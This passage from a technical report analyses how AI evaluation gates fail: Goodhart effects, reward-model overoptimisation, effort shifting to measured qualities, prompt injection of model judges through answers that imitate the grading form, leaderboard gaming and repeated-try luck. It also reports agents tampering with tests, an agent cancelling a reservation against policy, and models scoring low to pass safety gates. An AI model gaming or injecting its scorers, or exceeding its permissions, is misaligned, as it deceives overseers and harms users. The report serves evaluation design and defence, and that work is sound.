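| Pass mark | Average $G$ of admitted systems, ordinary error only | Average $G$ if 1% of systems fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.21 | 0.42 |
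| 5 | 2.68 | 0.05 |

Raising the mark from 3 to 5 excludes nearly all the honest systems but almost none of the cheating ones, which then make up 98% of the systems that pass. Marks far above 10 would start to select for ability again because the bonus has a fixed size, but this would not happen with power-law errors. A regulator who suspects gaming and tightens the threshold in response can easily make things worse.

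El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough limit on how selective a gate should be. If $\rho$ is the correlation between $M$ and $G$ before any selection, they suggest admitting no smaller a fraction than

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$$

A correlation of 0.9 would justify admitting about the top half, and 0.99 the top 14%. Admitting only the top 1% would require 0.99995. These figures are too strict as a general rule. When $G$ and the error are both standard normal, the correlation is 0.71 and the formula would justify no selection, yet tighter selection keeps helping. In one of the paper's own examples, where $G$ and the error both follow power laws, selection became harmful only when it admitted about one in four million. And if $G$ has a heavier tail than the error, the metric becomes more reliable as selection tightens.

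So a correlation measured on ordinary systems is not enough to judge whether a strict gate is safe. It is more useful to find the cases where the score and a careful check disagree most and work out how large the disagreement can get.

It also matters which systems have the large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of $G$, but has a heavier tail for worse systems. As selection tightens, the average $G$ of the selected systems falls without limit. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent and defines four outcomes.

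| Outcome | What happens as the pass mark rises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | $M$ stays informative and the average $G$ approaches its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, light-tailed independent error |
| Benign | The correlation fades to zero, but the average $G$ still approaches its maximum | Normal goal and error, with the goal varying more |
| Weak | The average $G$ stays below some level short of its maximum | Bounded goal, independent power-law error |
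| Strong | The average $G$ falls to its minimum | Exponential goal, heavy-tailed error that is largest when $G$ is low |

The two papers use "strong" differently. In the earlier one, it means a negative correlation among the selected systems. In the normal case, dependence between goal and error changes how fast $G$ rises but doesn't stop it from rising. In the heavy-tailed example, that dependence causes the result, and errors with a lighter tail make $G$ fall faster. The strong outcome is a real worry for tests of AI agents, because an agent that cannot repair a program has more to gain from tampering with the scorer than one that can.

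### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect scorer. Their scorers were reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer and are used to train language models. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

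They applied pressure in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. In both cases they measured the distance travelled as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, expresses how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 for a thousand answers. The gold score followed

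$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

with separate values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each method. At first the true reward rises along with the proxy's, but the $\beta$ term grows faster. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the $\beta$ term has already cancelled half of the gain that $\alpha$ alone would give. At twice that distance nothing is left of the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to 60,000, which makes it more than a curve fitted afterwards.

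Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Penalising distance from the original model, a common safeguard, worked no better than stopping early. Reinforcement learning also moved much further from the original model than best-of-$n$ did for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another.

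The normal-error model cannot explain these curves, since in that model more selection always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in the initial slope to regressional error and most of the later decline to the extremal variant, as the optimised answers become less like those the proxy was trained on. Under simplifying assumptions, they calculate that retraining the proxy on fresh labels $k$ times during optimisation adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final reward. Retraining reduces the extremal loss but not the regressional loss.

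They also noted that the gold model was only a stand-in for human preferences, so the curves leave out any difference between the two. All the main results came from one training environment. They did not expect to see adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might break down for models that were. That last limitation matters more in 2026, when agents do copy hidden answers and tamper with tests.

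### Later tests of the curves

The same rise and fall has since appeared in newer models trained with a different kind of scorer. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to satisfy rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model checks one by one. GPT-4o mini judged the answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much, separately graded the same test answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak.

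The stronger judge makes mistakes too. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias would shift its curve up or down but could not make it fall while the other curve rose. They concede that this doesn't rule out errors that change as the model changes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter reference, which gives credit for a criterion only when three judges from different model families all agree the answer meets it. Requiring unanimity lowers the reference score even for honest answers, so how much the gap grows during training is better evidence of gaming than its size.

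The rubric experiment also tested randomly leaving out 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to rely on one easy trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary. At the 50% setting, the 8-billion-parameter model's scores from the stronger judge late in training rose by 2 points on medicine and 7 on science. The peak scores hardly changed, and the science score still fell by 16.4 points, so the method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it.

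Not every metric follows this curve. In the simplest counterexample, from *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a proxy overstates every reward by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing by it does no harm. The paper also reports theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Better Call Reward* (2026) may have found a fall from the start in a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's accuracy dropped from 0.500 to 0.333 while the proxy reward rose, partly because the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. But three checkpoints and 84 questions are too few to establish the shape of a curve.

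Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimisation a given amount of checking can support. In their model, the possible gain in true reward satisfies

$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pC)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among answers, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $C$ the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log(pC)$, further optimisation adds nothing to the possible gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. For best-of-$n$, where $K$ is close to $\log n$, this means choosing among roughly as many answers as there are relevant comparisons.

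The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log C}$. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but either way the returns diminish quickly. With $p = 1$, 500 times as many comparisons raise the upper bound by only about 37%. The experiment selected answers from a fixed pool instead of training a model, and again no humans judged the results.

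A developer can plot this kind of curve for its own gate. While training against a fast scorer, it can regularly send a sample of outputs to a slower, independent check and stop when the score on that check levels off. The final decision then needs a fresh sample, because picking the checkpoint with the best check score favors checkpoints that scored well by chance.

### Effort moves to what the gate measures

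In the models so far, $G$ is a single quantity, but most target properties have several parts, and a test may measure only some of them. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem for employees in 1991. When a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some, stronger rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. This can happen without anyone falsifying anything, and the measured work does improve.

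Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the model to AI. An agent divides a limited amount of effort among $N$ qualities, and the evaluation covers $K$ of them. Quality $i$ has true weight $w_i$ and, if the evaluation covers it, reward weight $r_i$. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if measured} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if not} \end{cases}$$

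The alignment gap $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang propose estimating it by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

Suppose a coding agent's work is judged on two equally valuable qualities, whether the code works, which the gate tests, and whether it is secure, which the gate doesn't test. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it and all the weights are 1, the best split of effort is 50/50. At a gap of 0.5, working code has a weight of 1 and security has a weight of 0.5. With square-root returns, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of these weights, so it spends 80% on making the code work and 20% on security.

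| Alignment gap | Effort split | Working code (measured) | Security (unmeasured) | Total true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55/45 | +5% | −5% | −0.1% |
| 0.2 | 61/39 | +10% | −12% | −0.6% |
| 0.5 | 80/20 | +26% | −37% | −5% |
| 0.9 | 99/1 | +41% | −86% | −23% |

The gate shows an improvement in every row. Small gaps reduce overall quality only slightly because, near the best split, the gain in one quality almost offsets the loss in the other.

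Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, which a developer can estimate before release by testing how strongly the scorer responds to each quality. The index helps rank qualities by how much the agent is likely to neglect them. But they are wrong to claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight, meaning its index is below 1. Whether it does depends on how its index compares with the other qualities' indices. If the reward weight for working code in this example is 0.9 and the gap is 0.5, working code still takes 78% of the effort, well above the ideal 50%.

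### Is gaming inevitable?

Wang and Huang conclude that an agent will neglect whatever qualities its evaluation leaves out, whichever training method the developer uses. They call this neglect reward hacking. Their main result follows from four axioms that they say no alignment researcher should deny: quality has several dimensions, the evaluation reduces them to fewer, the agent responds to the evaluation, and the agent's resources are finite.

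The axioms alone don't prove this. A score equal to working code plus security reduces two dimensions to one, as the second axiom requires, but an agent that maximised it would still split its effort 50/50 because the score ranks every outcome correctly. The proof also assumes that the agent's reward covers some qualities separately and gives the rest no weight, and that the gap is above zero. Wang and Huang answer a similar objection by saying that a single score leaves most directions of quality uncontrolled. That does no harm if the score rewards the right direction.

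The conclusion is plausible for most gates, because real evaluations leave things out and no developer has a score that ranks every outcome correctly. But it depends on the score being incomplete, and a score can be finite without being incomplete. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion shrinks when effort on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one, for instance if careful programming makes code both work and resist attack.

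Their second result concerns agents with many tools. If every pair of tools can interact, the number of qualities worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Ten tools have 45 pairs and twenty have 190. Unless the evaluation budget grows as fast, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero. This follows if every pair can interact. But they also conclude that the damage must grow, citing a relationship between coverage and damage that their first result doesn't establish.

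In the square-root example with a gap of 0.5, the loss is 5% when the evaluation covers half the qualities but only 0.5% when it covers one in a hundred, because rewarding a single quality draws little effort away from the others. If the developer instead keeps the total reward the same and concentrates it on the qualities still measured, the loss rises as coverage narrows. With 100 qualities and a total reward weight of 100, it goes from about 11% at half coverage to 80% when a single quality receives all the reward. The danger in a narrow evaluation therefore comes largely from how much reward is attached to it.

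Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent will move from gaming its evaluator to degrading it, for example by producing work too complex for the evaluator to assess. They argue that as the agent grows more capable, extra effort on real work brings diminishing returns while the gain from confusing the evaluator increases, until the second overtakes the first. They have not shown in general that there is a single crossing point, and they assume that evaluations get no better at covering an agent's work as it becomes more capable. Their second conjecture, that greater capability could then leave the developer worse off, depends on the first. A developer can still recheck its scorer against human experts, at little expense, whenever a more capable model arrives.

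### When the loss is small enough to accept

A gate can be worth having even if it distorts effort a little. In the two-quality example, a developer that has measured a gap of 0.2 might reasonably accept a loss of 0.6%, especially if measuring the second quality would be expensive. This reasoning assumes that more of one quality can make up for less of the other, which is often false for safety properties. Code that works better does not compensate a customer whose data leaks. At a gap of 0.5, security falls by 37% while total value falls by only 5%, and if the agent has to reach a minimum level of security, the relevant figure is the 37%.

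Measuring the missing quality helps considerably, even if the coverage is imperfect. If the developer adds a security test and gives it half the reward weight of the existing test, the fall in security at the same gap shrinks from 37% to 15%, and the loss in total value from 5% to 1%. This calculation assumes that the new test measures security accurately, but the new test can be gamed too.

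## Choosing a scorer and setting a pass mark

A developer who adds a security test to a gate has to decide whether a program, a language model or people will score it. Each responds to different features of the work, so each can be gamed in different ways. The choice also affects where to set the pass mark, because random error produces false passes, and more of them if a system can retry the test.

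### Programs, judges and voters

A programmed test checks a result against a condition written in advance. Persuasive wording has no effect on it, but it passes anything that meets the condition. A model judge is a language model that reads the work and grades it, or picks the better of two answers. It can assess qualities that are hard to write as a condition, such as whether a reply is helpful, but it has to rely on how the work reads. Human voters also rely on how the work reads, and they may not check the facts.

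| Scorer | What it may wrongly reward | A check before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Programmed test | Work that fits only the tested cases; harm that the test doesn't look for | Add new cases after submission and read a sample of passes |
| Model judge | Length and fluency; a polite account of a bad action; text that imitates instructions | Submit worthless answers and see whether they score near zero |
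| Human votes | Length, formatting and confident errors; organised voting | Have experts check the facts in a sample of winning answers |

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared two ways of scoring customer-service agents on 2,160 simulated requests to an airline or a shop. A program checked the final state of the customer database against the correct one, while a judge read the conversation. When the judge assessed the same episode twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the program on only 56.2% of episodes. A judge's consistency alone is therefore little reassurance that its verdicts are correct.

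In one episode, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the episode. Human annotators confirmed 11 forbidden changes to the database, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the episodes the agent had handled correctly.

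A simple rule that flagged any database change when the task called for none caught all 11 forbidden changes without a language model. This was nearly guaranteed, since the rule matches the definition of a forbidden change. The rule also requires knowing in advance whether each task calls for a change, which a live service usually doesn't know. When a task does call for one, the rule would pass an agent that cancelled the wrong reservation. Even so, the judge missed failures that were obvious from the database.

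Programs can also miss policy violations. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues on the same airline tasks, in which 8–17% of the agents' changes broke policy even though the final database was correct. Programs can be too strict as well. In AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study of 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, rule-based scoring reported fewer successes than human experts did. It is sensible to use a program for every outcome that someone can specify and a judge for the rest, and to require a pass from both. This produces more false stops, but a bad submission has to get past two scorers that share few weaknesses.

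### When an answer acts as an instruction

None of the agents in Im's experiment was trying to fool the judge. Someone who is trying can also use prompt injection, which means putting text in the answer that changes what the model treats as its task. This can work because a model judge receives the grading instructions, the question and the answer as one continuous piece of text, and it has been trained to follow instructions that appear in what it reads. Headings or quotation marks can show where the answer begins and ends, but an answer can contain the same ones.

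*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which return the same text whatever the question and so deserve no credit. The main target was AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with reference answers, and the score is the share of comparisons won. Texts containing only self-praise or a request for a high rating won less than 1%. A text that imitated the layout of the judge's form, so that the judge read part of the answer as part of the form, won 76.8%. Adding a passage found by automated search raised this to 86.5%, while the best verified real model at the time had 57.5%. The search did not use the benchmark's questions, so keeping them secret would not have prevented this cheating.

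These win rates include AlpacaEval's length correction, which is meant to stop models from winning by being long-winded. The null text was short, and the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%, so a fix for one way of gaming the score made another more effective.

The judge had also done well on the usual check, agreement with people. GPT-4 matched the majority view of human annotators on 69.2% of ordinary answers, compared with 65.7% for individual humans. As with the medical grader in the previous section, this check did not cover unusual answers.

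Zheng and colleagues tried two defences, and both failed. The first kept the benchmark's real form private and published only paraphrases of it, but text developed on the paraphrases still won 92.1% of comparisons on the real form, with a small Llama 3 model as judge. The second, a filter for improbable-looking text, let through the version that won 76.8%. Using a different judge gave only partial protection. With two Llama 3 judges, the imitation form alone won less than 3% of comparisons, possibly because those models were worse than GPT-4 at following instructions. Adding the automated search raised its win rate to about 95% with both.

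GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these win rates don't show how often a current judge would fail. The weakness remains wherever a judge reads instructions and answers in the same input. Before relying on a judge, a gate's builder can test it with null answers that are empty, off-topic, identical for every question, or planted with instructions. If any of them score well, the scorer has a fault. The builder can also remove any markers used in the judge's prompt template from each answer, and have a person read the highest-scoring answers.

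### What voters reward

Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena, is the best-known leaderboard based on human votes. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, the probability that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

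where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 10 points means winning 51.4%.

Voters tend to choose longer answers. Zheng and colleagues reproduce human judgements in which annotators preferred the longer of two answers 64% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 78% for a large Llama 3 judge. These figures do not measure bias on their own, because a longer answer may be more complete. Measuring bias would require pairs of answers with the same content at different lengths.

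In April 2025, Meta entered a special version of its new Llama 4 Maverick model on the Arena leaderboard. Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. The operators published more than 2,000 of the special version's contests and arranged to test the public version. Surge AI, which sells human-checked data and so has an interest in the matter, says the special version answered simple questions with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI's staff reviewed 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them, and blamed voters' taste for impressive-looking answers. The reviewers were not independent, so this result is only a reason to investigate further.

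A leaderboard can correct for style by adding the difference in length or formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula and estimating how much it sways votes. The correction can overshoot if better models write longer answers for good reason. It also covers only the features it includes, so a developer can exploit others, such as a flattering tone.

Close rankings can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that dropping 0.003% of the matches can change which model comes first. An organised group that recognises a model's style could try to supply those votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports on defences built with the Arena's developers. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and the researchers proposed adding a login and a test to check that visitors are human. These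 measures make manipulation harder but don't rule it out.

### Private variants and the published score

The Arena also let developers test unreleased models under anonymous labels and publish only the score of the model they released. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. Meta's total was 43 when they included the Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer with models on the leaderboard, and they say their experience submitting those models prompted the study.

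The paper gives conflicting estimates of the benefit. A summary of findings gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Both refer to a simulation in which the variants' scores vary around an average of 1,200, so the gain depends on how much they vary. If the scores are normally distributed, the first estimate requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

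In an experiment on the real leaderboard, Singh and colleagues also entered the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different labels. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the 17-point gap is roughly what chance would produce. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and that 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance alone.

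LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants, subject to capacity. In its simulation, picking the best of 50 identical models after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points to the score, and the excess fades as new votes arrive. A rough calculation gives a similar result. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest of 50 such scores would be about 14 points too high on average.

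The two sides were partly measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out the operators' objections, separates luck from real differences between variants and argues that part of a benchmark's job is to help a developer find its best model. This is fair if the target property is what Arena visitors prefer. But if readers take the score as a measure of general ability, choosing among 27 variants by vote can favour the one with the most appealing style. New votes will not remove that advantage, because voters really do prefer that variant.

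The reply also does not disclose the hidden scores. Willison objected that a developer who can discard dozens of results has an incentive to game the system, and that the discarded scores would have been useful to the public. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every result and limiting the number of private variants, for example to three at a time.

Arena has since adopted a different remedy. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it marks the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have come in. This is stricter than its original promise, which covered only cases with more than 10 variants. But developers may still test several variants and receive the results privately.

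### The arithmetic of repeated tries

The same effect appears in any gate that a developer can attempt more than once. Suppose a test has 500 questions and a system's true accuracy $p$ is 50%. The standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.25}{500}} \approx 0.022$$

or about 2.2 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. If a developer tests 20 equally good variants and reports the best, the reported score will therefore be about 4 points too high. On new questions the winner would be expected to go back to 50%.

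Now suppose a system's true accuracy is 2 points below the pass mark. It needs to be lucky by 0.89 standard errors, which happens about 19% of the time. The chance of at least one pass in $k$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - 0.19)^k$$

or about 64% for five tries. The last column of the table gives the safety margin, meaning how far the pass mark has to be above the lowest acceptable accuracy so that a system just short of that accuracy has at most a 5% chance of passing in any of its tries.

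| Independent tries | Average excess of the best score | Chance that a system 2 points below the mark passes | Safety margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 19% | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 2.6 points | 64% | 5.2 points |
| 20 | 4.2 points | 98% | 6.3 points |
| 50 | 5.0 points | over 99.9% | 6.9 points |

The scores of variants that answer the same 500 questions are not fully independent, because an easy set of questions raises them all. If half of the variance is shared, the excess for the best of 20 falls from 4.2 points to about 3, but the shared half still makes every variant look better or worse than it is.

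Developers may not realize how many attempts they have made. Rewording the prompt after a poor result, discarding a run that crashed and choosing among saved versions of a model all create another chance to get a good score by luck. When a model must score low to pass a gate, the same habits make it look less dangerous than it is.

### Margins, limits and fresh questions

Setting a pass mark starts with a safety margin. If customers need an accuracy of at least 50% and the developer gets one try, the pass mark on 500 questions should be 53.7%. A system with a true accuracy of 55% will then fail 28% of the time, even though it meets the customers' requirement. With 2,000 questions, the pass mark could drop to 51.8%, and the same system would almost never fail.

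The tester then has to fix the number of tries before testing begins, set the margin to match and record every attempt. If there are enough questions for five separate tests, averaging the results is much better than counting only the best one. A system 2 points below the mark passes at least one of the five tests 64% of the time, but passes only about 2% of the time when its results are averaged over all 2,500 questions.

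A developer can still choose among variants by comparing them on one set of questions, much as it would choose a checkpoint during training. It then sends only the winner on to fresh questions for the final decision. If the winner fails and the developer submits another variant, that counts as a second try. The fresh questions have to be as hard as the first set, which the tester can check by running a few older models on both.

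Questions that look new may repeat earlier ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts visitors typed into the Arena in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer that had kept the December prompts would have seen part of January's test in advance.

*A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (Wang, 2026) gives a small example of a gate that reuses its questions. An agent shopped in a simulated web store using a library of skills, such as choosing which search result to open. A language model proposed changes to the skills, and the gate kept a change only if the average reward rose on the same 20 held-out shopping tasks. Over six runs, the gate recorded an average gain of 0.0064 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. When Wang tested the final libraries on 60 new tasks, the reward had fallen by 0.0486.

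Selection by luck would produce this pattern, but the evidence is weak. Wang argues that noise could not have produced opposite signs at these magnitudes, but gives no interval for either figure. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.35, which is plausible for this store, an average over 20 tasks has a standard error of 0.08, far more than the recorded gain. Even with all six runs combined, a drop of 0.05 would be within about two standard errors of zero. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of task. It still shows that 20 tasks provide little information about whether a change helps, especially if the gate reuses them for every proposed change.

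### Reusing a held-out test

Fresh questions are expensive, but two methods from 2015 make a held-out test last longer. A developer can score well by luck, but if it sees its score after every attempt, it can also use that score to plan the next one and gradually fit its system to questions it has never seen. The two methods address this second problem.

The reusable holdout, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, puts a program between the developer and the test. The developer has a working set of questions, and the tester keeps a held-out set. For each version, the program follows these steps:

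1. It scores the version on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it reports the working-set score. The developer already knew that score, so it learns almost nothing about the held-out questions.
3. If the difference is larger, it reports the held-out score with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the tester has to supply new questions.

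With a threshold of 3 points, if a version scores 58% on the working set and 57% on the held-out set, the developer sees 58%. If it scores 64% on the working set and 57% on the held-out set, the developer sees a score near 57%, which warns them that the version has overfitted. A reported score can be wrong by about the size of the threshold, so the pass mark needs extra margin. The guarantees are also much stronger with thousands of questions than with hundreds.

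The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, is simpler and suits a leaderboard. It shows the best score so far and changes it only when a new version beats it by at least a fixed step. If the step is 2 points and the leaderboard shows 50%, a version that scores 51.4% leaves the display at 50%, so the developer can't tell whether it did slightly better or much worse. A version that scores 52.4% changes the display to 52%, because the Ladder also rounds scores to the nearest step. This hides small lucky gains, which a competitor could otherwise collect and combine.

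A gate can reveal even less by reporting only pass or fail. Until the first pass, the developer gets the same reply each time, so the replies don't help it choose what to try next. The chance of a false pass in $k$ tries is then at most $k$ times the largest chance in any single try, however the developer plans its attempts. With a 1% chance per try and a limit of five tries, it is at most 5%.

None of these methods fixes a bad scorer. A null answer that gets a high score from the judge on the old questions will get one on new questions too. The methods also don't stop a developer from specialising in the kind of task the test contains, even if the developer never sees the questions.

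### How much of the test to disclose

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask whether secrecy can discourage that kind of specialisation. In their model, society cares about many tasks, the tester knows only some of them, and the developer may know others. If the tester publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the tester draws a task at random from a private set, the developer does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up, which may include tasks the tester has never heard of.

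The benefit depends on what the developer expects. A developer that expects a mathematics test in English will prepare for one, whether or not the test is secret. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most $4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}$, where $B$ is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the developer's expectations are from the tasks' real importance, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss can never exceed $B$, so the bound is informative only when TV is below a quarter.

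Secrecy also wears off, since every published result reveals some tasks. If the tester reveals $k$ tasks in each of $t$ rounds, out of $|\mathcal{F}|$ possible tasks, the bound becomes

$$\Delta_t \leq 4B\,\frac{kt}{kt + |\mathcal{F}|}$$

A test with 400 possible tasks, 10 of which are revealed each month, stops being informative after about 13 months. Using fewer tasks per round reveals them more slowly but makes each score noisier. Truong and colleagues propose continually adding tasks that the test has neglected, for example after users report failures. In simulations built from answers to a standard multiple-choice benchmark, the loss grew steadily when the tester didn't add such tasks, and rose and then fell when it did. The simulations used a formula to represent the developer, so they show how the mathematical model behaves, not how companies do.

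They also give a formula for how many tasks to use per round. With 400 possible tasks, a correction rate of 10% per round and a standard deviation of 0.5 between task scores, the formula gives about three tasks. The average of three such scores has a standard error of nearly 0.3. That might be acceptable for a long-running leaderboard, but it is too large for a gate decision that rests on one result.

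An earlier section reported work on strategic classification in which hiding a rule could increase its errors. Truong and colleagues reach a different result partly because they assume that all preparation brings real improvement on the tasks. If a developer could cheat instead, a secret test may only make the cheating harder to plan.

A developer that fails a secret test can't tell whether its system was bad or a question was wrong, and outsiders can't judge whether the test is relevant. Truong and colleagues accept that private benchmarks can be harder to audit. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) counts any organisation that hides part of its evaluation process as a private evaluator, so it includes the Arena, even though anyone can vote there.

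Uneven disclosure is worse than full disclosure or none, because it favours whoever sees more. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the Arena's share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a model judge, so the result does not show how much the same data would help in human votes. The size of the advantage there is therefore uncertain, but a developer that has seen more of the likely questions still has one.

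A gate's builder should keep the live questions secret but can publish the target property, the pass mark, the number of tries, the method for drawing questions and a few sample questions. The judge's instructions can probably be public too, since publishing only paraphrases of them gave little protection in the null-model study. An outside expert can inspect the secret questions under a confidentiality agreement. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the question file before the test, to prove later that nobody changed it.

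After the decision, the developer should be able to see the questions its system failed and challenge any it thinks are faulty. The tester then has to retire every question it has shown, so a tester that offers appeals needs a larger supply of questions. If a challenge succeeds, the tester should rescore every system that answered the question, including those that passed.

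## Setting thresholds on training compute and other inputs

Every test in the previous section needs a finished model. Governments also have to decide which developers must run these tests, because requiring them of everyone would burden thousands of projects that pose little danger. Laws in Europe and the United States use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a first filter. Developers have to plan and pay for this compute in advance, so they know the approximate total before there is a model to test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* therefore covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the compute threshold.

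### Counting the operations

For a language model, a good estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and $D$ the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each parameter and token, the computer performs about two operations to make a prediction and about four to work out the adjustment. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion training tokens takes $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just under the EU's line of $10^{25}$. Another trillion tokens would bring it to $1.02 \times 10^{25}$. For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. This matches the Austrian regulator's estimate, which Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports.

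Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe both approaches. Suppose 10,000 chips with a peak speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second run for 30 days. At 35% of peak speed, the total is $9.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, and at 45% it is $1.17 \times 10^{25}$. Near the threshold, an honest assumption about efficiency can therefore determine whether the law applies.

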